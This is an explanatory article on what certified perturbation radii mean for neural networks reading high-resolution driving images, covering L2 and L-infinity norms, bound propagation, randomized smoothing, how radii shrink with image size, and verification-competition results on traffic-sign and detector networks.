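# What certified perturbation radii mean on high-resolution driving images

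## What does a certified perturbation radius say?

A certified perturbation radius is the distance by which one image's pixel values may change while a mathematical guarantee about one neural network's output still holds. Driving systems use neural networks to name traffic signs in camera images, mark which pixels show road, and draw boxes around pedestrians. In 2013 researchers discovered that changes too slight for a person to notice can make such a network give a wrong answer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the following decade as a cat-and-mouse game, in which one group published a defence and another broke it with a stronger attack. Since a failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack, certification tries to avoid this cycle with a proof that covers every change within a stated limit, including changes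 nobody has tried.

Certified radii are usually small, often one or two brightness steps out of 255, while the images from a car's camera are large. Judging what such a radius is worth requires knowing how it measures a change and exactly what it guarantees.

### Measuring a change

A digital image is a list of numbers, called *values*. A colour image has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds 6,220,800 values. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a *grey level*.

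The *perturbation* is the list of differences produced by subtracting the original image from an altered one, value by value. A norm reduces this list to one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. Researchers mostly quote L-infinity radii in grey levels out of 255, and L2 radii on a scale where full brightness equals 1.

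Take an image of only four values: 100, 150, 200 and 50. An altered version has 102, 149, 200 and 52, so the differences are 2, −1, 0 and 2. The L-infinity norm is 2 grey levels. The L2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3 grey levels, or 3/255 ≈ 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale. Two other perturbations bring out how the norms differ:

| Perturbation, in grey levels | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0, 2 | 2 | 3 (0.012) |
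| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 (0.016) |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 (0.012) |

An L-infinity radius of 2 admits the even brightening in the second row and excludes the single larger change in the third. An L2 radius of 3 grey levels excludes the brightening and admits the single change. Albarghouthi (2021) makes the same point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* with a handwritten 7 that has one white dot added to its black background. The dotted image is at distance 1 from the original in both norms. But an L-infinity radius of 1 admits every possible image, including all-black and all-white ones, whereas an L2 radius of 1 allows large changes to only a few pixels.

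An L-infinity radius leaves all values free to move at once, and this is why testing cannot replace proof. In the 1920 by 1080 frame, a radius of a single grey level admits up to 3 to the power of 6,220,800 different 8-bit images, a number with almost three million digits. (What a given radius permits also depends on how many values the image has, and so on the camera's resolution.)

### The property that has to hold

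Mangal and colleagues give the standard definition, in which a network F is ε-locally robust at an image x if F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε defines the *perturbation set*, the altered images over which the proof must hold. The condition F(x′) = F(x) states what the output must do on that set. Albarghouthi treats the two as a precondition and a postcondition, and the postcondition can be any property that one can write down and check, not only an unchanged class. Verifiers, the programs that search for the proof, generally turn the postcondition into an inequality. *Fast and Complete* (2020) defines the task as proving or disproving that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the set. For a sign classifier, f could be the score for "stop sign" minus the score for "speed limit", with one such inequality for each rival class.

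For a classifier, the predicted class must stay the same within the radius. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on, so each pixel's label must stay the same. A single unstable pixel, such as one on the edge of a kerb, would prevent the whole frame from being certified, so methods for road scenes let the model abstain on such pixels. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) guarantee that every pixel the model labels keeps its label within the radius, but give no guarantee for pixels on which it abstains.

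For a detector, which draws boxes around objects, a natural property is that some box still overlaps the object well enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser property from the annual contest for verifiers. At least one of the network's 845 candidate boxes must still predict the same object with a confidence above a threshold. The description gives no figure for how closely that box must fit. The images are 52 by 52 pixels.

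For a controller that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, the property is a limit on how far that number may change. There is no standard limit, and Mangal and colleagues note that the definition of robustness for continuous outputs varies with the application. The closest case in the contest is a controller for a taxiing aircraft, whose output must stay within a band around the output of a simpler linear model. Its inputs are four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Another network generates the camera image from these numbers, so the pixels cannot vary freely. Two certificates with the same radius may guarantee different things, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which property was certified.

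### Bound propagation

To produce a certificate, a verifier can replace each input value with the range it may take and carry these ranges forward through the network, layer by layer, until it has a range for every output. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ applies ReLU to z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 49. On the original image, x₁ is 100 grey levels and x₂ is 150, so z and the neuron's output are both 1. Within an L-infinity radius of 2, x₁ can range from 98 to 102 and x₂ from 148 to 152. z is smallest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, which gives 196 − 152 − 49 = −5. In the opposite case, z is 204 − 148 − 49 = 7. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier only has to apply it to these two values to find that the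 output lies between 0 and 7. Suppose also that the network gives the right class whenever the margin, 10 minus this output, is positive. The margin is between 3 and 10, which proves that the network gives the right class for every combination of inputs in the range, including fractional grey levels. At a radius of 4, z can reach 13 and the margin can fall to −3, so the verifier can't prove this.

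For a full classifier, the verifier's last step is to compare the range of possible scores for each class. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

Interval arithmetic loses information about how values depend on each other. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network that adds its input to the negative of its input, so it always outputs zero. For an input between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and gets −1 to 1, because it ignores that both ranges come from the same number. Deep networks contain many such dependencies.

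Tighter methods track how a neuron's output depends on its input. In the neuron above, plain ranges allow any output from 0 to 7, whatever the value of z. Albarghouthi describes a construction that instead encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope 7/12. At z = 1 the lines allow only outputs between about 0.6 and 3.5, though for negative z they also allow some negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the main methods by how they trade time for precision. Interval bound propagation is the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly carries linear bounds back through the network in one pass. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of those bounds by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives the tightest results short of an exhaustive search.

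Independent ranges for each value form a box, so they suit L-infinity sets, which are boxes. An L2 set is round, so a verifier that works with ranges has to enclose it in a box and prove the property for the box's corners too, which the certificate doesn't require.

### Randomized smoothing

The other main route treats the network as a black box and yields L2 radii directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which the methods for road scenes build. One adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, runs the network on the noisy copy, records the class, and repeats this many times. The class with the most votes is the output of a new, *smoothed* model. Let p be the probability that the network returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. The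 smoothed model's output then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for p = 0.5 and about 0.674 for p = 0.75. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is about 0.17. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used these values on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with 0.75 as the probability that a pixel's leading label had to exceed. Noise of σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels in every value, so it is far larger than the perturbations it protects against.

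A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among all networks that would produce the observed p, the one whose winning class loses the most probability has a flat class boundary at right angles to δ. For that network, the winning class's probability drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖ equals R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

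Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the method estimates a lower confidence limit from samples and uses that in the formula. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

A bound-propagation proof is deterministic and applies to the network itself, leaving aside rounding errors in computer arithmetic. A smoothing certificate holds with high confidence and applies to the smoothed model. At a 0.1% chance of error, ten thousand certificates could include about ten false ones. In practice, a smoothing certificate doesn't protect a car that runs only the bare network on the raw frame; the car would have to run the vote as well. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certifying one image took 110 seconds.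 A quick vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but produced no clear winner on 12% of the images. But the smoothing theorem applies to networks of any design or size. Anani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only probabilistic methods of this kind scaled to large datasets and networks.

### When no certificate comes out

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a network that lacks the property. It is *complete* if, whenever it doesn't certify the network, it produces a counterexample, which is an altered image inside the perturbation set for which the property fails. Bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete, so it either finds a proof or stops without an answer. Smoothing is sound except for its chance of error, and it may also fail to certify a stable answer, for instance because the sample was small.

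An input can therefore be robust even if a verifier fails to certify it. The network that adds a number to its own negative always outputs 0, so its output stays above −0.5 for every input, but interval arithmetic fails to prove this. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot establish. They also report that for networks with ordinary training, verifiers can certify only a small percentage of the images that attacks fail to break.

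Splitting into cases removes the looseness because the neuron in the worked example is a straight line within each case, which bounds can match exactly. It outputs 0 when z is negative and z when z is positive. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that once the verifier has split every ReLU and enforced the conditions of each split, the bounds are exact and the method is complete. But each split can double the number of cases. Finding the exact minimum is in general NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all instances as networks grow.

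In the same paper's results for one network that reads handwritten digits, the share of test images certified depended heavily on the verifier. At an L-infinity radius of 46 grey levels, ERAN certified 0.5% of the images and the paper's own verifier certified 19.2%. The empirical upper limit was 37.3%.

These percentages are *certified accuracies*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated radius. Certified accuracy depends on that radius. One of the smoothed models of Cohen and colleagues classified 57% of its test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 37% at an L2 radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0.

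In practice, even a complete verifier can run out of time before it proves a property or finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks with α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, at up to 1,000 seconds each; 2,994 ended undecided. Two of the networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, and were checked at an L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels. The first classified 83.54% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of checks undecided. The second, a wider version, reached 85.37% and 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided check had instead proved a correct answer robust, certified accuracy would have been 72.62% for the first network and 74.61% for the second, putting the second ahead. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, and which network scores higher can depend on how long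 the verifier is allowed to run.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate concerns one image. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images in an hour, and a certificate for one frame covers the next only if the next lies within its radius. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often certificates would be available for similar images. Mangal and colleagues describe a stricter use, in which the system checks each input as it arrives and the model abstains whenever the check fails. When the model abstains in a moving car, the car needs another basis for its decisions.

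The proof also doesn't cover changes outside the perturbation set. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel leaves the scene the same to a person, but it can change pixel values along sharp edges by a hundred grey levels or more. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the usual norm-based sets are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The output may change just beyond the radius or stay the same much further out, and the proof doesn't establish which.

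The definition compares F(x′) with F(x) without reference to the true content of the image. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate proves that it will make the same mistake for every perturbation within the radius. Cullen and colleagues imagine a useless classifier that returns the same class for every image with a probability of 0.75. By the smoothing formula, its radius would be 0.17 everywhere at σ = 0.25. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes such cases on a test set, where every image has a label. Frames from a car on the road have no labels, so a certificate computed there cannot show whether the answer is right.

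## What does the same radius allow at different image resolutions?

An L2 radius limits the total change over a whole image, so the average change it allows per pixel value shrinks as the number of values grows. The same L2 radius is therefore a different guarantee for images of different sizes.

### Converting between the norms

Let d be the number of values in the image. If a perturbation changes no value by more than ε, its squared changes add up to at most dε², so its L2 norm is at most ε√d. An L2 ball of radius R, the set of all perturbations with an L2 norm up to R, therefore contains every perturbation that changes no value by more than R/√d. This is the largest L-infinity radius that fits in the ball, because a perturbation that changes every value by more than R/√d has an L2 norm above R.

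| Image size | Values (d) | √d | Even change allowed by R = 0.5, in grey levels | L2 radius needed to allow 1 grey level everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 6,220,800 | 2,494 | 0.05 | 9.78 |

A radius of 0.5 covers any perturbation that changes each value by up to two grey levels on a thumbnail, but only up to a twentieth of a grey level on a camera frame. These limits come from R/√d, where R is the radius and d is the number of values in the image. R/√d is also the largest root-mean-square change the radius allows, whatever the perturbation's shape.

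An L2 ball also contains perturbations that concentrate the change in a few values. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the smoothing formula gives R = 0.82. This is 209 grey levels, so the squared changes may add up to 209², or about 43,700. One value may change by 209 levels, or 17 values by 50 each, or 437 values by 10. If each value changes by a single level, about 43,700 of them can change, which is 0.7% of the values in the 1920 by 1080 frame. That is enough to brighten a 120 by 120 pixel square by one grey level in all three colours.

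Cohen and colleagues similarly describe a radius of 1.0 as allowing one value to change by 255, ten values by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each. These limits are the same for every image size, but a thousand values are a third of a 32 by 32 image and 0.016% of the camera frame.

An L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels allows the same change per value at any resolution. Proving robustness within that radius becomes harder as the image grows, because more small changes can add up inside the network. The output of a neuron that takes a weighted sum of the image's values can shift by up to the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. On the camera frame, the same radius includes perturbations with an L2 norm of 19.6.

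### Radii below one grey level

Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one grey level in at least one value, so an L-infinity ball with a radius below one grey level around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. If the network reads the stored values directly, a certificate for 0.33 or 0.05 grey levels covers only one possible input, the original image, and running the network once on that image gives the same information.

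This applies to the L-infinity figure, not to the L2 ball it came from. At R = 0.5, the L2 ball still contains 8-bit images in which up to 16,256 values have changed by one level. That is 0.26% of the values in the camera frame.

The argument also assumes that no processing between the file and the network produces steps finer than one grey level, but resizing usually does. If software averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels, the results come in steps of a quarter of a grey level. Changing one stored value by one level then changes the network's input by 0.25, which is within a radius of 0.33 at the input.

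Cameras may also output more than 8 bits. A 12-bit value has 4,096 levels, so if it covers the same range, about 16 of its steps equal one 8-bit grey level. A radius of 0.33 grey levels then spans five steps. A radius of 0.05 grey levels is still less than one step, so no other 12-bit frame lies within it.

Normalisation changes the unit in which a radius is measured, but not the set of possible images. Many networks subtract a fixed constant from each colour channel and divide by another. The results are fractional, but each still corresponds to one of the 256 stored levels. If the divisor is 0.225, a radius of 0.5 measured after normalisation is only 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before normalising, so their radii refer to the original image.

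### Smoothing and L-infinity radii

Dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives a valid L-infinity radius, but it is tiny for large images. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Two papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise avoids this shrinkage for L-infinity if the certificate relies only on the vote.

Both papers cover the family of Lp norms. An Lp norm raises each absolute difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L2 is the case p = 2, and as p grows, the norm approaches the largest difference, which is L-infinity. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same distribution. For a large class of such distributions and p above 2, they proved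 that the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For L-infinity this is 1/√d. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound for L2 does not shrink as d grows.

The proof uses the sum of the noise. Suppose a network adds up all d values in an image and answers "stop sign" if the total is below a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is only σ√d. Brightening every value by ε doesn't cancel, so it raises the total by εd. This increase equals the noise's standard deviation when ε is about σ/√d.

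On the camera frame with σ = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, the noise in the total of all values has a standard deviation of about 159,000 grey levels. If a network that decides by this total answers "stop sign" on 75% of the noisy copies, brightening every value by 0.017 grey levels adds 107,000 to the total and lowers that share to 50%. A real sign classifier is very unlikely to work this way, but a certificate computed from the vote alone can't rule it out.

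Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the requirement that the noise be independent from value to value. They found that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values if smoothing is to guarantee an L-infinity radius ε for every possible base network, on every image where the winning class leads the runner-up by more than δ in the vote.

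The argument has three steps:

1. The cloud of noisy copies around the original must overlap heavily with the cloud around any altered image within the radius. Otherwise some network could tell the two clouds apart, and its vote would change by more than δ.
2. Two clouds overlap heavily only if the noise is wide compared with the shift between them. A perturbation that changes every value by +ε or −ε has an L-infinity norm of ε but an L2 length of ε√d, so along its direction the noise must be wide compared with ε√d.
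3. At least d/2 such directions exist at right angles to each other. For an image of two values they would be (+ε, +ε) and (+ε, −ε). By Pythagoras' theorem the squared widths add up, so the total squared noise must grow like ε²d², or ε²d per value.

This gives an average over the values. Blum and colleagues extended the result to nearly all of the values by removing the one with the most noise, applying the same argument to the rest, and repeating.

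Blum and colleagues' theorem includes a constant, so it can be applied to the camera frame. For an L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels and δ = 0.5, the root-mean-square noise must be at least 2√d/20 grey levels. That is 5.5 levels on a 32 by 32 image, 39 on a 224 by 224 image and 249 on the camera frame, out of a brightness range of 255. Blum and colleagues did not try to make the constant tight, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 7,400 levels to give the same guarantee on the frame. The theorem therefore allows for other noise that improves on Gaussian noise by a constant factor, but the noise required must still grow at least as fast as √d. They conclude that dividing the L2 radius by √d is almost optimal for smoothing.

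These results limit methods that treat the network as a black box. Bound propagation uses the network's weights, so neither theorem restricts the L-infinity radii it can prove.

### Does the L2 radius shrink as well?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, derived a limit on L2 radii too. It holds for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, and has the form

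r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p / (1 − 5×10⁻⁷))

Here p is again the winning class's share of the vote, and Ψ⁻¹ gives the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a given share of the noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequence as an upper bound on the L2 radius that falls in proportion to 1/√d.

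For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this description is wrong because the other factor, Ψ⁻¹, grows with d. The squared length of a noise vector is the sum of d squared draws, each σ² on average. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors therefore have length close to σ√d, and so Ψ⁻¹ is close to σ√d for any ordinary value of p. The two square roots cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ. With σ = 0.25 on the camera frame, noise vectors have a length of about 624, and the limit is 5/2,494 times 624, or 1.25. A unanimous vote over 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only 0.95, so the limit doesn't restrict the result.

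The limit falls if σ falls as the image grows. Wu and colleagues plotted the limit with σ = 1/√d, as did Xia and colleagues, which keeps the total length of the noise near 1 at every resolution. The noise then has a standard deviation of 4.6 grey levels per value on a 32 by 32 image and 0.1 on the camera frame, far below the noise used in the smoothing experiments above. Whether the L2 radius shrinks in practice therefore depends on how much noise per value a network can tolerate on larger images.

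### Larger pictures and larger noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that tolerable noise should grow with resolution. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but hard in the small one.

A smoothed model for small images can provably be extended to images twice as wide and twice as high, with double the certified L2 radius. The new model averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels and then runs the same network. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so if the original model used noise of standard deviation σ, the larger image can have noise of 2σ and the network still receives noise of σ. The vote is therefore unchanged, and the radius doubles because, for a given vote, it is proportional to the noise added to the image.

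Doubling the width and height also doubles √d, so in this best case the L-infinity equivalent, R/√d, stays the same instead of shrinking. If the change is spread evenly across the image, the larger L2 radius allows the same change per value as the smaller one did.

Smoothing needs an L2 radius of 9.78 to cover every change of one grey level on the camera frame. With a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies, that requires a σ of about 2.6, or 655 grey levels. If the model first averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the noise drops to 0.32, which some networks can handle. But the network then works on a picture of 240 by 135 pixels, where a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the original frame is only 5 pixels tall. This approach therefore depends on the small picture being enough for the task, but people buy high-resolution cameras largely for tasks that need more detail.

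Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show little of the gain that this argument predicts. ImageNet images at 224 by 224 are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, so with the full gain, certifying an L2 radius of 3.5 on ImageNet should be about as easy as certifying 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 43% at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it had already fallen to 12% at 3.0, a radius that corresponds to about 2 grey levels per value.

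The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and more classes make every radius harder to certify. Still, the experiments used noise of 0.25 to 1.0 on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 67% to 44% over that range. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise notes that certified L2 radii do not increase on datasets with larger images. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on noisy images can ease the limits in practice, but the networks in this comparison were already trained this way.

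The evidence supports a middle position. Certified L2 radii stay roughly level as images grow, so their L-infinity equivalents fall roughly as 1/√d.

### Attempts to certify more

Xia and colleagues tried to certify larger radii by splitting the image. Their method, dual randomized smoothing, assigns the two diagonals of every 2 by 2 block of pixels to different sub-images, so each sub-image gets half the pixels. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each sub-image, and the model adds the two networks' votes.

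An attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two halves. To change the result, the L2 norms on the two halves must add up to at least s = σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the winning class's shares in the two votes. The norm of the whole perturbation is the square root of the sum of the two squared norms, which is smallest when the two norms are equal. The certified radius is therefore s/√2. If both networks are as confident as one network was on the full image, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one.

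On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.5, dual smoothing raised certified accuracy from 48.4% to 52.0% with ordinary noise training, and from 46.2% to 53.4% with a denoising network in front of the classifier. At a radius of 2.0, it reportedly rose from zero to 21.0% with ordinary noise training. Much of that increase is due to the setup, because the comparison stopped at σ = 0.5, where ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 19% at a radius of 2.0 by using σ = 1.0.

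The factor √2 is the same at every resolution. On the camera frame, it would increase a radius of 0.5 to 0.71 and the change per value, if spread evenly, from 0.05 to 0.07 grey levels.

A larger gain requires more information about the network than a single vote provides. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* adds a vote under a different noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case networks that the ordinary formula has to allow for. Under assumptions about how the network behaves under noise, the certified L2 radius can then grow in proportion to √d, so the L-infinity equivalent would no longer shrink. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this as the only approach up to then with both proofs and a possible solution to the dimension problem. Someone would still have to check the assumptions for a network that reads camera frames.

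*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a limit on how quickly the base network's output can change with its input, which also gives a larger radius than the vote alone.

Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *RRISE* (2026) puts the GPU time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours, and trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also tries to reduce the number of samples. Both start from the standard formula for the radius, so neither removes the division by √d.

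### Resizing before the network

Driving systems often shrink a camera frame before passing it to a network. A radius can then refer to perturbations of either the network's input or the original frame, and the method of shrinking determines how the two relate.

Suppose the software shrinks the frame by averaging blocks of k by k pixels. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so a perturbation with L2 norm r on the frame has a norm of at most r/k at the network's input. A certificate for radius R at the input therefore also certifies radius kR on the frame. With k = 4, the 1920 by 1080 frame becomes 480 by 270, and a certified radius of 0.5 at the input becomes 2.0 on the frame. Both radii come from the same proof, although the second is four times as large. A perturbation of either size, spread evenly over its image, changes each value by 0.2 grey levels.

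When an image is shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels before it reaches the network, an L-infinity radius certified for the smaller image also holds for the full-resolution one, because averaging can't make the largest change larger. The proof also covers some perturbations far outside that radius. If half the values in a block rise by 50 levels and the other half fall by 50, the average doesn't change, so the network receives the same input.

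If the software instead keeps only one pixel from each block, an L2 radius of R at the input is still R on the frame, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation on the pixels that are kept.

Unlike averaging, enlarging an image increases the L2 norm of a perturbation. A sign recogniser might crop a 32 by 32 pixel region from the frame and enlarge it to 224 by 224 by repeating pixels. Each pixel's change then appears 49 times, which multiplies the perturbation's L2 norm by seven. A certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input therefore corresponds to a radius of about 0.07 on the camera's own pixels.

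Rounding can invalidate these conversions. Suppose a block of 16 values has an average of 100.44, which the software rounds to 100. Raising one value by two levels lifts the average to 100.56, which rounds to 101. Rounding has turned a change of an eighth of a grey level into a full level, so a certificate for less than one grey level at the network's input no longer covers it. A radius at the input can be converted to one at the camera only if the proof includes the rounding step or the software passes the unrounded averages to the network.

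## How large are the radii certified on road images?

Researchers have certified L2 radii of about 0.2 to 0.8 on full-size street scenes. If the change is spread evenly over the frame, these radii allow 0.02 to 0.08 grey levels per value. The certificates come from randomized smoothing, so they hold with high confidence rather than certainty. Verifiers based on bound propagation are used for perturbations of whole grey levels, but on much smaller images, and in the 2026 contest none could certify any traffic sign.

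### Traffic signs

The contest includes three *binarized* networks that classify German traffic signs. Most of their weights and intermediate results can only be +1 or −1, which keeps the networks small enough for a car's limited computing hardware. They take images of 64 by 64, 48 by 48 and 30 by 30 pixels, and classify 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% of the test signs correctly, respectively.

The task uses three randomly chosen test images for each network, with L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The radii have no stated unit, but they are almost certainly in grey levels, because on a 0-to-1 scale even a radius of 1 would admit every possible image. With three networks, this makes 45 checks, each with a limit of 480 seconds.

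The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier on all three of the contest's tasks listed here. All its proofs are deterministic.

| Task | Network | Input in pixels | L-infinity radius in grey levels | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Three binarized networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
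| Object detection | Reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | Not stated | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Everyday photographs | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 | Not stated | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The proofs for traffic signs are missing mostly because the networks are not robust at the radii tested, rather than because of limits in the verifier. In 36 of the 45 checks, some image within the radius gets a different answer, so the property is false. The checks cover nine images at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels. The three largest radii account for at most 27 of the 36 counterexamples, so at least nine come from the radii of 1 and 3, and one of those two radii must have at least five. Any counterexample within 1 grey level is also within 3, so at least five of the nine images have a counterexample within 3 grey levels.

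The nine undecided checks may be true or false. Binarized networks are hard to analyze with bound propagation because they apply a sign function, which turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1. If a neuron's input can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, its output can be +1 or −1, so a small uncertainty in the input becomes the largest possible uncertainty in the output. Only two other tools settled any of the 45 checks. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and PyRAT found one.

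Nine images are too few to estimate certified accuracy, and the task description mentions no training against perturbations. Networks trained for certification do better, but they lose accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66% at a radius of 2 grey levels has a counterpart trained for a radius of 8. That counterpart classified only 57.19% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

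Larger pictures with more classes are harder still. On TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the same design classified 41.21% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 27.81% at a radius of 1. A wider version gained less than one percentage point on each measure. The German collection has only 43 kinds of sign, so a sign classifier trained this way might do better, but the contest includes no such network.

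### Detectors and larger inputs

The detection result looks much better, with 66 of 72 checks proved, but the property is loose because only one candidate box needs to keep predicting the object. The designers also replaced YOLOv2's main network with a much smaller one and trained it on adversarial examples. They describe the perturbations only as bounded, so we don't know what radius the 92% success rate applies to.

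Most of these proofs needed more than plain bound propagation. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting any neuron into cases, proved 8 of the 72 properties. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, which do split cases, proved 64 each. (An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote Vibecheck over two months.)

The detector's 52 by 52 input has 0.13% of the pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame. Shrinking the whole frame to that size would make a pedestrian 40 pixels tall about two pixels tall. A system could instead run the detector on small crops of the frame, but it would then need another way to choose the crops.

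α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the contest's checks on VGG16, an older and much larger image classifier, so the number of parameters alone doesn't prevent a proof. The checks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. Changing only a few pixels leaves most of the network's early calculations fixed, which makes the bounds much tighter. The contest report doesn't specify how many checks let all the values vary, or by how much, so the result doesn't establish that a verifier can certify a radius of a whole grey level on a photograph of this size.

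More tools now attempt to verify networks like VGG16. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools and lists VGG16 in the secondary track. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools and moved VGG16 to the main track, where a benchmark needs votes from at least half the participants, but only four tools proved anything on VGG16.

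The 2026 contest also began requiring the altered image in a counterexample to lie exactly within the stated perturbation limits. Earlier contests accepted images slightly outside them, which in effect enlarged the radius.

The largest input in the contest's overview has 1.2 million values, about a fifth as many as the running example. It belongs to a Collins Aerospace benchmark of six checks, and four tools found counterexamples for all six. The contest has no task in which every value of a full camera frame may vary.

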